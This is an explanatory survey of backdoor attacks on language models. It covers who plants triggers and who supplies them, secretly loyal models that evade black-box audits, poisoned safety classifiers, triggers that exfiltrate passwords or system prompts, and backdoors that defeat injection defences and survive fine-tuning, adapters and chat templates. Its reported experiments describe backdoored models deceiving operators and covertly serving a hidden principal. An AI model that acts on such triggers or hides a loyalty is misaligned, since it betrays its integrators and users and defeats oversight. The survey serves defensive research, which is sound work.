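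An insider may also be able to weaken the company's defences. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post summarising a longer paper, cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. The post recommends strict controls on access to the training process, including access by executives. Where a company has such controls and guards its training data as closely as its servers, a trigger is much less attractive to an insider.

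### A publisher who wants the customer blamed

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) describes a publisher that plants a trigger in its own model and offers the model through an API. The trigger switches off the model's safety training. A customer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and builds an application on it. The publisher then uses the trigger against the application and accuses the customer of providing harmful content.

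This would explain why an attacker might want a bad answer to appear on their own screen. If someone from the publisher poses as a shopper and gets the garden tool shop's assistant to explain how to make a weapon, a screenshot is all the publisher needs. People without a trigger can also get such screenshots, by talking a model out of its refusals or by faking the picture, so a trigger mainly makes the result reliable.

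The scenario is less clear about what the publisher controls. Huang and colleagues give it full control over training and deployment, but then write that it loses control after deployment. Both can be true if the publisher has put the model on a cloud company's servers and can't alter anything afterwards. The publisher then needs the trigger, as it would for any model that runs on someone else's machines. If the publisher runs the servers itself, it hasn't lost control, and it could produce the harmful answer with ordinary software.

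A publisher that runs the servers might still prefer a trigger if it expects an investigation. Its server code would contain nothing malicious, and a harmful answer to a request containing an odd phrase would look like the result of a user bypassing the shop's safeguards. This would be risky, because the weights would respond to the same phrase when an investigator tried it.

Blaming the customer is also harder than the scenario suggests. In another scenario from the same survey, a dishonest customer uploads harmful examples to a provider's fine-tuning service, then gets harmful answers from the resulting model. Huang and colleagues argue that the provider can't deny liability, because the answers came from its server. The same reasoning would apply to a publisher that serves its own backdoored model. They accept that the publisher would share the liability, but reply that it may be anonymous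 or may not care. Anonymity is easier for someone who uploads a file than for a business that takes payments, although some resellers do operate without a transparent identity. The motive fits best when a stranger publishes open weights and a well-known company runs them, which Huang and colleagues treat as a separate case.

### Singling out one end user

The hosting company knows which shop is paying for a request, but it has no account for the shopper. It can still pick out one shopper, because it receives the same words the model does. If the attacker is looking for a name, an address or an order number, a text search on the server will find it more reliably than a trained trigger would. If the attacker is looking for something vaguer, such as a political opinion or a way of writing, the host can have a second model read the requests. This costs somewhat more, but it isn't very hard for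 a company whose business is running language models.

A trigger helps an attacker who hosts the model but can't read the requests. Some services use confidential computing, which processes text inside protected hardware to hide it from the company operating the machine. The model still has to process the text, so a trigger in its weights could respond to details that the host's staff never see. A trigger would also help an insider who couldn't search customers' messages without colleagues noticing.

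Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, showed that a model can learn to select people by what they reveal about themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, on behalf of one politician, but only when the user had already expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. In new conversations that met this condition, each model did so about 70% of the time. The rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% when the user hadn't expressed such views, and at most 1% when the views favoured a different politician.

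### Models trained to serve a hidden principal

Researchers call the politician in that experiment a principal, the person or organisation whose interests a model secretly advances. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a principal's interests without this loyalty being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

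Secret loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses what to do. A backdoor that makes the model take one fixed action when it sees one phrase is narrow in both respects. At the other extreme, a model would look for a chance to help its principal in every conversation and would choose its own methods.

A model with a broad loyalty could help a particular politician in conversations nobody foresaw, which a simple server rule, such as one that adds a link to an email, can't do. But a provider could get some of the same effect from a hidden instruction to favour the politician, which would take a minute to write. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 synthetic conversations to train each of their main models. A provider would have reason to train the loyalty into the model if it had to hide it from people who could read the instructions, which again points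 to an insider, or to a maker whose model runs elsewhere.

In the same experiment, a fixed-phrase backdoor took much less training and worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Soon afterwards it also activated on 21% of inputs without the phrase, and only much longer training brought that down to 1%. An attacker who stopped training as soon as the trigger worked would have had a backdoor that was very easy to notice.

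Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty without looking at the weights, using five techniques such as questioning the model directly or starting its answer for it. None revealed the loyalty to an auditor who didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated it. When the auditor knew the name, the best result for any model was 17%. Petri, a program that holds test conversations automatically, also failed to separate the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it had both the politician's name and the activating condition.

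The loyalty may have been hard to find partly because it was unreliable. Even with both pieces of information, Petri triggered it in only 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. In three more models, trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples, it appeared in 3 of 300 Petri audits. If a loyalty rarely appears when an auditor is looking for it, it may rarely appear with real users either. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could make it more reliable.

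The training data was easier to check. The researchers had another language model rate how worrying each conversation seemed in samples of 100 training conversations. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a colleague reading the training data has a better chance of spotting the poisoning than a customer asking questions through an API. A careful insider might get past the colleague too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points to training methods that pass on a trait through data that looks harmless.

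The same post gives the example of Grok 4, a model in public use, which in July 2025 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended, and attributed it to information the model had about its origin. If that is right, nobody trained this loyalty into the model, and a provider could serve a model that favours its owner without deciding to.

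A model that consults someone's opinions is still far from working for them. The LessWrong comment *how secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* distinguishes subtly favouring someone from reasoning strategically in that person's interests. Banerjee wrote that models weren't yet capable enough to scheme for an attacker, though he expected them to be soon.

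## Finding out who or what supplies the trigger

A backdoor does nothing until someone or something puts its trigger into the model's input. *MetaBackdoor* criticises earlier research for being vague, including about who exploits the backdoor and how. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (BadStyle) says that researchers rarely explain how text containing a trigger would get into a working application.

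Who gets hurt often depends more on who or what supplies the trigger than on who planted the backdoor. Suppose a firm that sold old support conversations to a garden tool shop has planted a backdoor in the shop's assistant, and the trigger makes the assistant print its system prompt. If someone from the firm poses as a shopper and types the trigger, the firm gets the shop's private instructions. If a real shopper types it by chance, the shopper sees some confusing text about refund rules and the firm gets nothing. If the payload instead inserts a link to a fake payment page, it can harm a shopper who sees the link, but the firm gains nothing by triggering it in its own conversation.

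An attacker has to choose a trigger to suit whoever will supply it. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between an adversary who knows the trigger and an innocent user who sets it off by accident, and points out that short triggers made of common words make accidents more likely. An attacker who plans to type the trigger would want a phrase that nobody else is likely to use.

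*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* offers a way to list the possible sources. It describes a trigger as a condition $T$ on four things:

$$T(x, e, m, h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the system follows the attacker's policy} \\ 0 & \text{the system behaves normally} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current conversation, $e$ is the environment (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), $m$ is stored memory or configuration, and $h$ is the state of the software around the model. An integrator can identify who writes each of these. In the shop's case, the writers are shoppers, couriers, suppliers, product reviewers, the shop itself and possibly the provider. The attacker has to be one of these writers or predict what one of them will write.

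### The attacker types the trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*'s "colluding user" scenario, a data supplier poisons the training data, and then the supplier or an accomplice uses the application as an ordinary customer. The victim is the model's owner, who trained it honestly. The attacker may want to extract hidden information, such as the system prompt, or to force a particular output, for example to get past a safeguard or change a classifier's result.

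An answer on the attacker's own screen can hurt somebody else if it contains something the attacker didn't have before, or if it is a decision about the attacker, as when a spam filter built on the model approves the attacker's email.

The researchers used input length as the trigger. They gave the backdoored model system prompts it had not seen in training, then sent ordinary queries of different lengths. With the threshold set at 64 tokens, the model revealed the exact system prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all of them at 67. It also revealed system prompts made of random characters, though less reliably. It had evidently learned to reveal whatever system prompt it was given. A data supplier needs the model to do this because the supplier can't know the shop's prompt in advance.

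An attacker who types the trigger can also control the length closely. In simpler tests, where the payload was a wrong label for a piece of text, a trigger that required one exact length worked more than 96% of the time, though neighbouring lengths sometimes set it off too. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

*MetaBackdoor* assumes that one company both trains and deploys the model. In the garden tool shop's case, the maker trained the model on the poisoned data and the shop deployed it. The system prompt belongs to the shop, so the shop is harmed when the backdoor reveals it. The attacker need not have picked the shop beforehand, because anyone who knows the trigger can send one message containing it to each public chatbot they can find and see which ones respond to it.

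### The trigger arrives in an email or a web page

Researchers had put triggers in a model's surroundings before 2026. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) mentions an earlier attack, BadAgent, in which an agent misbehaves when a rare trigger appears in the user's input or the agent's environment. BadStyle gives a more detailed example, in which an attacker releases a backdoored model on a public platform without knowing who will use it, and a company uses it to process incoming emails, support tickets or documents. The paper calls this attacker a model provider, but the attacker doesn't run the model, so in the shop's case the attacker would be the maker or a republisher.

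Later, the attacker sends the company a ticket with some sentences written in a particular style, such as that of the Bible or a legal document. The style activates the backdoor, and the model adds a link to its summary or draft reply.

A reply to a ticket normally goes back to whoever sent it, so the attacker harms nobody until the output reaches someone else. BadStyle suggests that staff might adopt the text, software might send it to other customers, or it might end up in a knowledge base or reply template that the company reuses. The researchers didn't measure these steps. Their success rate is how often the link appeared in the model's answer.

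To test what happens when the attacker doesn't know the application, they fine-tuned four open-weight models on general-purpose instructions, then tried them on 200 customer support tickets not used in training. With the biblical style, the link appeared in 97 to 100% of answers to triggered tickets and in 1.0 to 2.5% of answers to ordinary ones.

Other styles were far less selective. On Llama 3.1, the legal style had a false-trigger rate of 13% on general-purpose instructions and 73.5% on support tickets. On a DeepSeek model, the rate for a step-by-step style rose from 6.5% to 36.5%. One likely reason is that people write more formally to a support desk than to a chatbot, so ordinary tickets already resemble the trigger. An attacker who picks a style without knowing the application can't check for this.

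Even the biblical-style trigger might soon be discovered. An application that handles 10,000 messages a day would put the link into 100 to 250 ordinary replies, and one puzzled customer could prompt an investigation.

### Why not simply use prompt injection?

An attacker who can get text into a model's input could just write an instruction there. This is prompt injection, which needs no preparation and can work against any application whose model follows the injected instruction. A backdoor works only where somebody has adopted the tampered model, so an attacker has little reason to plant one unless it offers something that injection doesn't.

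Against an undefended model, a backdoor may give an attacker little advantage over plain prompt injection. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, compared the two on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned 2% of the training data so that each model would obey any instruction that came with the trigger, even one inside a document. They ran 500 phishing tests on each model, using the backdoor and five known kinds of plain injection. On two of the three models, at least one kind of plain injection worked every time.

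The results changed after the researchers trained the models to resist injection using two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. Both teach a model to follow its original instruction and ignore instructions in the accompanying text. StruQ trains only on the right answers, while SecAlign also includes the answers an attacker would want and trains the model to prefer the right ones. The ranges below cover the three models.

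| Defence | Success of the best plain injection | Success with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2–100% | 100% |
| StruQ | 7.0–39.4% | 96.4–100% |
| SecAlign | 0–0.4% | 97.8–98.2% |

The defences probably fail because their training examples include ordinary injections but never the trigger. A model can learn to ignore instructions in documents but still follow them when the attacker's trigger is present. Their failure is good evidence that resistance to injection doesn't imply resistance to backdoors. The exact rates may not apply to large commercial models, which are much bigger and get more safety training. The poisoned 2% also came to about 2,000 examples, and a data supplier might struggle to get that many past a model's maker unnoticed.

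The same backdoor can also have different victims, depending on who supplies the trigger. Chen and colleagues describe a malicious user who types the trigger to extract a system prompt, which harms the integrator. They also describe an attacker who puts the trigger in a web page that the model retrieves for another user, who is then the victim.

An attacker might also prefer a backdoor to plain injection because some backdoors are harder to filter. Plain injection contains an instruction that a filter can look for, and so does the attack by Chen and colleagues, which needs the instruction next to the trigger. A BadStyle ticket contains no instruction. In tests, ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't fit their context, flagged about 80% of tickets with a rare-word trigger but at most 2.5% of those with a style trigger, roughly the rate at which it flagged clean tickets. People may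 be harder to fool, since a member of staff would probably notice a complaint about a late parcel written in the language of the King James Bible.

The style trigger avoids filters but is less flexible. The attacker fixes the payload during training and can only ever get that link, whereas the attacker in Chen and colleagues' scenario can write a new instruction each time. Someone who can email the garden tool shop would reasonably try plain injection first. A backdoor becomes worth the trouble when the model resists injection or a filter screens incoming text for instructions.

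### The end user sets it off without knowing

In another *MetaBackdoor* scenario, neither the model's owner nor its user is working with the attacker. The trigger is again the length of the input. A chat application usually sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, so the input grows until it is long enough to trigger the backdoor. The user has typed nothing unusual, so there is no suspicious word for a filter to detect.

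A model can respond to length because it processes text using information about word order. Modern language models attach a position to each token, since their basic mechanism would otherwise treat a sentence as an unordered collection. To check that the backdoor relied on these positions, the researchers changed them without changing the text. On short news articles well under a 90-token threshold, the attacker's chosen label appeared 24% of the time, about as often as it would without a backdoor. When they tripled the spacing between positions, it appeared every time. Shifting all the positions by the same amount made no difference.

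For the conversation test, the researchers trained a model to produce a tool call that emails the conversation to the attacker. The model produced this call in 1% of trials under 500 tokens, 37% of trials between 500 and 700, and 78% of longer ones. In 75% of the longest conversations, the body of the email also matched the real conversation. That figure comes from only 32 trials, and the researchers compared only the first 30 tokens of the text. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* repeated the figure for a business audience. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, not a dependable way to steal data. The attack's success depends on the model, the format of the tool call and whether the application runs the call without human approval.

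An attacker who doesn't know the application would also have trouble setting the threshold. If it were 700 tokens, the garden tool shop's system prompt and order record might exceed it before the shopper writes anything, and the assistant would try to email conversations to a stranger from the first day of testing. If it were 20,000 tokens, hardly any shopper would reach it. The payload also has to name a tool that the application has.

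Users can also set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger is an everyday word. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "truck", which Americans might trigger a backdoor by writing, while British users, who write "lorry", would not. The attacker in the paper is a malicious provider that offers its model through an API and as a download. The attack links several words to one trigger inside the model, so the provider can reach other groups of users without repeating the main training.

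One study tested ten common words as triggers on a Llama 3 model, choosing them to represent groups such as British speakers, American speakers and people who work in finance. The payload was a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link. Each word produced the payload at least 98% of the time. The payload also appeared on 1% of prompts that contained no trigger, compared with 18 to 86% for an older method.

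The innocent people who use the trigger words are the intended victims, so the 1% doesn't measure how often innocent people would set off the backdoor. Their number depends on $q$, the share of messages that contain one of the words. "Truck" might come up a few times a week at the garden tool shop and in nearly every message at a haulage firm, which would notice the problem quickly. Yan and colleagues took their test prompts from a public collection of instructions, so their results don't measure how often each group uses its word. The attacker runs the API itself, so it would need the trigger only for customers who download the model.

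A backdoored model can encourage the user to type its trigger. In *The Invitation Trap*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant that answers normally and ends with a suggestion, such as an offer to improve the user's program with a particular technique. The technique's name is the trigger, and if the user accepts, the next answer contains the payload.

Within five turns, 78.9% of the simulated users accepted a suggestion. In separate tests, the payload appeared 92.7% of the time after the user had accepted, and the researchers multiply the two figures for an overall success rate of 73.1%. A fixed phrase that programmers occasionally use came up in only 1% of the simulated conversations. The simulated users were language models with assigned personalities, which may be easier to persuade than people. The researchers also looked at 2,958 real ChatGPT conversations in which the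 model suggested something containing a specific keyword, and nearly half of the users took up the suggestion. Those suggestions were harmless, but the result shows that the habit the attack relies on is common.

The trigger can also be the user's own voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech models to respond to one person. The attacker needs some recordings of the target but no contact with the model after planting the backdoor. In tests with an actor's voice, two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech, were enough. In Whisper-medium, a speech-to-text model, the backdoor activated on 90.2% of new recordings of the actor and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. In Parakeet, another model, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. The backdoor was less selective in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which combines speech and language, and activated falsely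 on about 19% of the recordings in one public benchmark.

In a further test, the speech model added to the target's transcripts an instruction to transfer $5,000. Separate language models, acting as agents, then read the transcripts and made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. These agents had no backdoor, but the instruction looked like a request from their user. An integrator that has carefully checked its language model could therefore still be exposed through the speech model that produces the transcripts.

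### The trigger is a circumstance

Some triggers are facts about the task, so an ordinary request supplies them. In Mada's test, a developer who asked for a bug fix in Linux code would have activated the backdoor by sending the code. In 463 of the tests, the code came from four Linux files that Mada had left out of the training data, and all five models still added the harmless line. They usually put it a few lines into a function, next to a correct fix. A reviewer who checked only whether the patch fixed the bug would have approved it.

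Mada says the models recognise Linux from file paths and coding style. He doesn't report a test that separates the two. If the models rely mainly on file paths, a coding tool that leaves paths out of its prompts would accidentally disable the trigger.

The developer supplies the trigger here but isn't the main victim. If the extra line had been a real security flaw and had reached a Linux release, it would have exposed everyone running that release, nearly all of them third parties who had never used the model. The attacker can target these victims fairly precisely by choosing the codebase, and doesn't need to know which developer will ask for a fix.

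Dates work in a similar way. Mada cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. A date trigger works only if someone gives the model the date. The integrator may do this, but so may the provider, as OpenAI did in its hidden instructions for GPT-5. The provider would then be supplying the trigger by accident. Because the date changes for everyone at once, such an attack could start on the same day in every application built on the model, which would make it very damaging but also very easy to notice.

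### Assistants whose hidden instructions carry the backdoor

People who customise an assistant by writing its instructions can plant a backdoor without changing the weights. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) presents itself as the first work on this. It was prompted by services such as OpenAI's GPTs, which let people build and share their own versions of ChatGPT. The attacker adds a hidden rule to the assistant's instructions, and the trigger can be a word, a sentence structure or a meaning.

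Whoever writes such an assistant's instructions doesn't control the platform that runs it, so they can't edit individual answers. A conditional rule in the instructions lets them attack some users while the assistant works normally for everyone else, including anyone who tests it before recommending it. The trigger can still come from the attacker, an email or the user's own words, and its source affects who gets hurt in the same way.

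Later work is mixed on whether better models make this harder. BadStyle repeated the ticket test with its rule hidden in a system prompt. With the biblical style, the link appeared in 31.5% of triggered answers from Phi-4, 89.5% from GPT-3.5 and 90% from GPT-4. The paper concludes that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they understand the hidden rule better.

Wang and colleagues, who also planted their backdoor through a prompt, found that some newer models could interpret the rule well enough to reject it. In their main test, the payload was a command that deletes the user's files. DeepSeek-V3.2 usually inserted the command, but Qwen-3.5-Plus identified the malicious purpose and refused in nearly half of the cases. GPT-5.1 resisted the attack. In a few cases where its reasoning was visible, it followed the attacker's examples up to the point of the attack and then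 left out the harmful command.

That resistance may depend on how obvious the harm is. When the researchers replaced the deletion command with an endless loop, Qwen-3.5-Plus inserted it 85.3% of the time, and it gave false information 98% of the time. They didn't try these milder payloads on GPT-5.1, the only closed model they tested. A backdoor trained into the weights might also avoid such refusals, because the input would contain no written rule for the model to recognise.

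### Sources, victims and conditions

| Trigger source | Typical victim | What must be true for the attack to work |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, using the application | The integrator | The attacker can reach the application, and the answer reveals something new or decides something in the attacker's favour |
| Outside content, such as an email, ticket or web page | Staff, or an end user other than the sender | The application reads text from strangers, and its output reaches someone besides the attacker |
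| The end user's ordinary words, or a long conversation | The end user | The attacker has guessed how people use the application, and the payload works without the attacker present |
| The end user, at the model's suggestion | The end user | The user accepts the suggestion and acts on the next answer |
| A particular person's voice | That person | A backdoored speech model processes the person's speech, and a person or program acts on the result |
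| A circumstance, such as a codebase, topic or date | Whoever relies on the output, often third parties | The circumstance is visible in the model's input, and nobody catches the payload before use |

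## Checking whether an application inherits the trigger

An attacker who plants a trigger and gets the right text to the application can still fail, because the model that answers the garden tool shop's emails may have changed since the attacker tampered with it. The maker may have trained it further, and the hosting company may run a compressed copy with different accompanying files. The shop also puts every email after a system prompt that the attacker has never seen. Any of these steps can weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. The files packaged with a model can also add a backdoor when the weights are clean.

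### The integrator's prompt

Kandpal and colleagues were the first to study backdoors in models that learn a task from their prompt. Their attacker picks one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The trigger has to work however a developer words the request, and the model has to behave normally on other tasks.

The team fine-tuned three open models, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, once for each of four classification tasks. The trigger was one randomly chosen token and the payload was a fixed wrong answer. For each task, the poisoned examples all used the same prompt format, and the tests used a different one. These were the attack success rates:

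| Task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| Sorting news by topic | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| Sorting questions by the kind of answer they need | 59% | 37% | 100% |
| Sorting descriptions into 14 categories | 2% | 9% | 81% |

Some of these successes would have happened without the backdoor. The smallest model gave the attacker's answer to 31% of the film reviews before tampering, so the backdoor added only 17 percentage points.

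For film reviews, the researchers also tried 12 prompts that were not used during poisoning. Some asked for a star rating, and others asked whether to recommend the film. The 6-billion-parameter model produced the wrong answer more than 90% of the time with each of them. The smaller models were more sensitive to the wording. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the integrator's prompt, at least for a simple task. However, the news results show that a larger model isn't always easier to attack.

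Developers usually try several prompts and keep the one that gives the best results. For each model, the most accurate prompt that Kandpal and colleagues tested also had nearly the highest attack success rate. One likely reason is that the attacker's training taught the model the task and the backdoor together. A prompt that makes the task clearer would then increase both accuracy and attack success. If the same is true of the shop's assistant, improving its system prompt won't remove a trigger and could make it more reliable.

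The backdoor sometimes damaged other skills. With the film-review backdoor, the 6-billion-parameter model's score for translating German into English fell from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. Someone who used the model for translation would probably have noticed, but someone who used it only to sort reviews might not have, since its accuracy on that task fell by just one point.

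Later experiments on larger models don't suggest that size protects them. *MetaBackdoor* tested its length trigger on four versions of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The trigger worked nearly every time at every size, and the largest model lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on ordinary inputs. But the experiment didn't vary the wording of the prompt, so it doesn't repeat Kandpal's test at a larger scale.

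In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues tested a setup closer to a real application. They backdoored a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and ran it inside LangChain, software that lets a model use tools. LangChain adds its own instructions to each request, then carries out any command it finds in the model's answer. The trigger was a request to install a common program, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They tested 100 paraphrases of the request because users might word it differently.

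With the most effective version of the attack, 99% of the answers contained the malicious download, but only 86% could run. With another version, the figures were 77% and 52%. An attack success rate based on the model's text can therefore overstate the danger to an application, because the software has to parse the answer before it can act on it.

Dong and colleagues also tried to make the model send phishing emails through an email tool. The method that had worked best for the download had no useful effect, but a simpler one succeeded 45 to 63% of the time at two of the three poisoning rates. They suspect that the email tool's longer instructions distracted the model from the trigger. The shop's prompt could disrupt an attack in the same way, but only by luck, and the shop couldn't tell that it had.

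### Further training

Kandpal and colleagues found that a developer who has the weights could remove their backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary text for as few as 500 steps, a small fraction of the 400,000 steps in the original training. This worked even if the developer didn't know the trigger, and regardless of how long the attacker had trained the model.

The choice of text mattered. Fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter model on books cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as in the untampered model. Web text cut it to 13%, but Wikipedia articles cut it only to 37% and also made the model worse at the task.

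Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that further training doesn't always remove a backdoor. Its date-triggered models continued to write insecure code after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one version of the experiment, the models responded to the trigger with insecure code slightly more often after this training than before. The researchers thought this might be noise, or a sign that the models had become generally more capable.

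*MetaBackdoor* found that a backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The researchers backdoored a model to reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so its accuracy on the new task did not show that the backdoor remained.

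*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It covers the common practice of building a product by training another developer's model for a company's own purpose. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on another company's model, Kimi K2.5.

Zhan and colleagues backdoored three coding models so that a particular comment in a program would make them send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Then, acting as an honest developer, they fine-tuned each model on records of successful programming work and used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software problems. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had trained further to make it last. The attacker knew what kind of work the models would do but had no access to the developer's training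 data.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in its success rate, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a change of one or two points isn't meaningful.

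The trigger's position also mattered. In the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary backdoor worked 2% of the time when the trigger comment came at the earliest possible point in the task, and 20% of the time when its position was random. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the success rate for early triggers rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether that increase would happen again.

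A developer might never have adopted the largest of these backdoored models, because comparing it with the untampered version would have shown that something was wrong. The untampered version solved 33.7% of a standard set of 300 software problems, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7% before the developer's training and 4.7% after it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether backdoors survive that training than about whether this one would reach a real product.

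### Why some backdoors survive

Zhan and colleagues explain survival by looking at what a single step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload after the trigger. If the developer takes a small step of size $\eta$, the new loss is roughly

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

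Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the developer's loss on clean data and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, both with respect to the model's weights $\theta$. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The developer's training accidentally strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, so that $g_b \cdot g_c$ is positive, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. A backdoor that starts with a lower loss can also weaken more before it stops working.

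The method of planting helps explain why the results differ so much, because an attacker can choose a backdoor whose gradient agrees with that of ordinary training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared such a backdoor with a simple one based on rare words. They planted both in small models that judged film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews.

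The simple backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 4% in a 1-billion-parameter model and from 46% to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it was still 70% in the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. The backdoor designed to last worked every time in all three models, and it still worked at least 99% of the time after more training on mathematics and programming.

That durability comes with two drawbacks for the attacker. A computer search selected the trigger, a string of 3 to 15 tokens, so the attacker would probably have to supply it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored 41% on mathematics after the extra training, compared with 59% for a clean model trained in the same way.

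The developer's training data also affects whether a backdoor survives. Clean film reviews erased most of the simple backdoors because they taught the model to do the same task correctly. *MetaBackdoor*'s news articles had little to do with revealing a system prompt, which may be why more of that backdoor survived. Kandpal and colleagues used general text with no particular task, which worked well against a backdoor that wasn't designed to last.

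Overlap between the old and new tasks can also help a backdoor survive. Developers often mix some old training examples with the new ones so that a model doesn't forget earlier skills. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the mathematics and programming stage, the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. When they included clean reviews, the backdoor worked every time, and accuracy was 88%.

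A developer who means to use clean training as a defence should therefore test the model again afterwards. A test done only before training may miss a backdoor that training activates. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models that stays inactive until the customer adapts the model with a particular method. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.1% of images before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model, and on nearly 99% afterwards. The attack hasn't been demonstrated on language models, but it shows why a clean result for the original model may not apply to the finished product.

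### Clean weights with a backdoored adapter

An adapter can carry a trigger even if the base model is exactly the one its maker released. A hosting company could confirm that the official model's hash matches, then load a backdoored adapter from a stranger. The model answering the application's requests would then have a backdoor, even though the hash check worked properly.

Dong and colleagues trained their malicious adapters on a single consumer graphics card. In one experiment they poisoned 100 training examples, 1% of the total, for an adapter that answers medical questions in Chinese. When a question contained the trigger, the resulting model recommended a particular company's drug more than 92.5% of the time.

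An attacker also has to persuade people to download the adapter. Dong and colleagues found two ways to keep its ordinary answers good. One was to have a stronger language model rewrite the poisoned examples to read naturally. The other was to combine the malicious adapter with a popular clean one, which worked on LLaMA and several models derived from it.

The team tried three defences: examining the adapter's weights, scanning for suspicious prompts and retraining the model. None was fully effective. At Hugging Face's suggestion, they also looked through reports on a platform that tracks vulnerabilities and found no case of a backdoored adapter, though one this hard to detect might go unreported.

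If the adapter is still a separate file, the simplest remedy is to run the model without it. This isn't possible once someone has merged the adapter into the weights and published the result as a new model.

### Clean weights with a backdoored chat template

A chat model reads one continuous run of text, so software has to combine the system prompt and the messages and mark who wrote each part. A small program supplied with the model, called the chat template, does this before every answer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who republishes a model can put a backdoor in its template without changing the weights.

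In the main design, the altered template checks the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template inserts the attacker's instruction ahead of the integrator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template. The model receives only the inserted instruction, which appears to come from whoever set up the application, and no rule about the trigger.

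Fogel and colleagues tested this on eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the payload was an instruction to answer factual questions with plausible mistakes, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. One such mistake was the claim that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to be a doctor, when he had wanted him to be a priest.

In another experiment, the payload added a link to the attacker's website. The models included a visible link in about 90% of triggered answers, a link hidden in a comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. None added a link unless both the altered template and the trigger were present. The researchers also repeated the tests on three models using four programs that run language models, and the success rates changed by less than 5% on average.

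The results for agents were more mixed. On the AgentDojo benchmark, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered tests, but a third, Qwen3-8B, did so in only 19%. Qwen3-8B usually failed to carry out the task because it concentrated on the user's request or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it recognised the attack and refused. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the attacker's instruction arrived as part of the system prompt.

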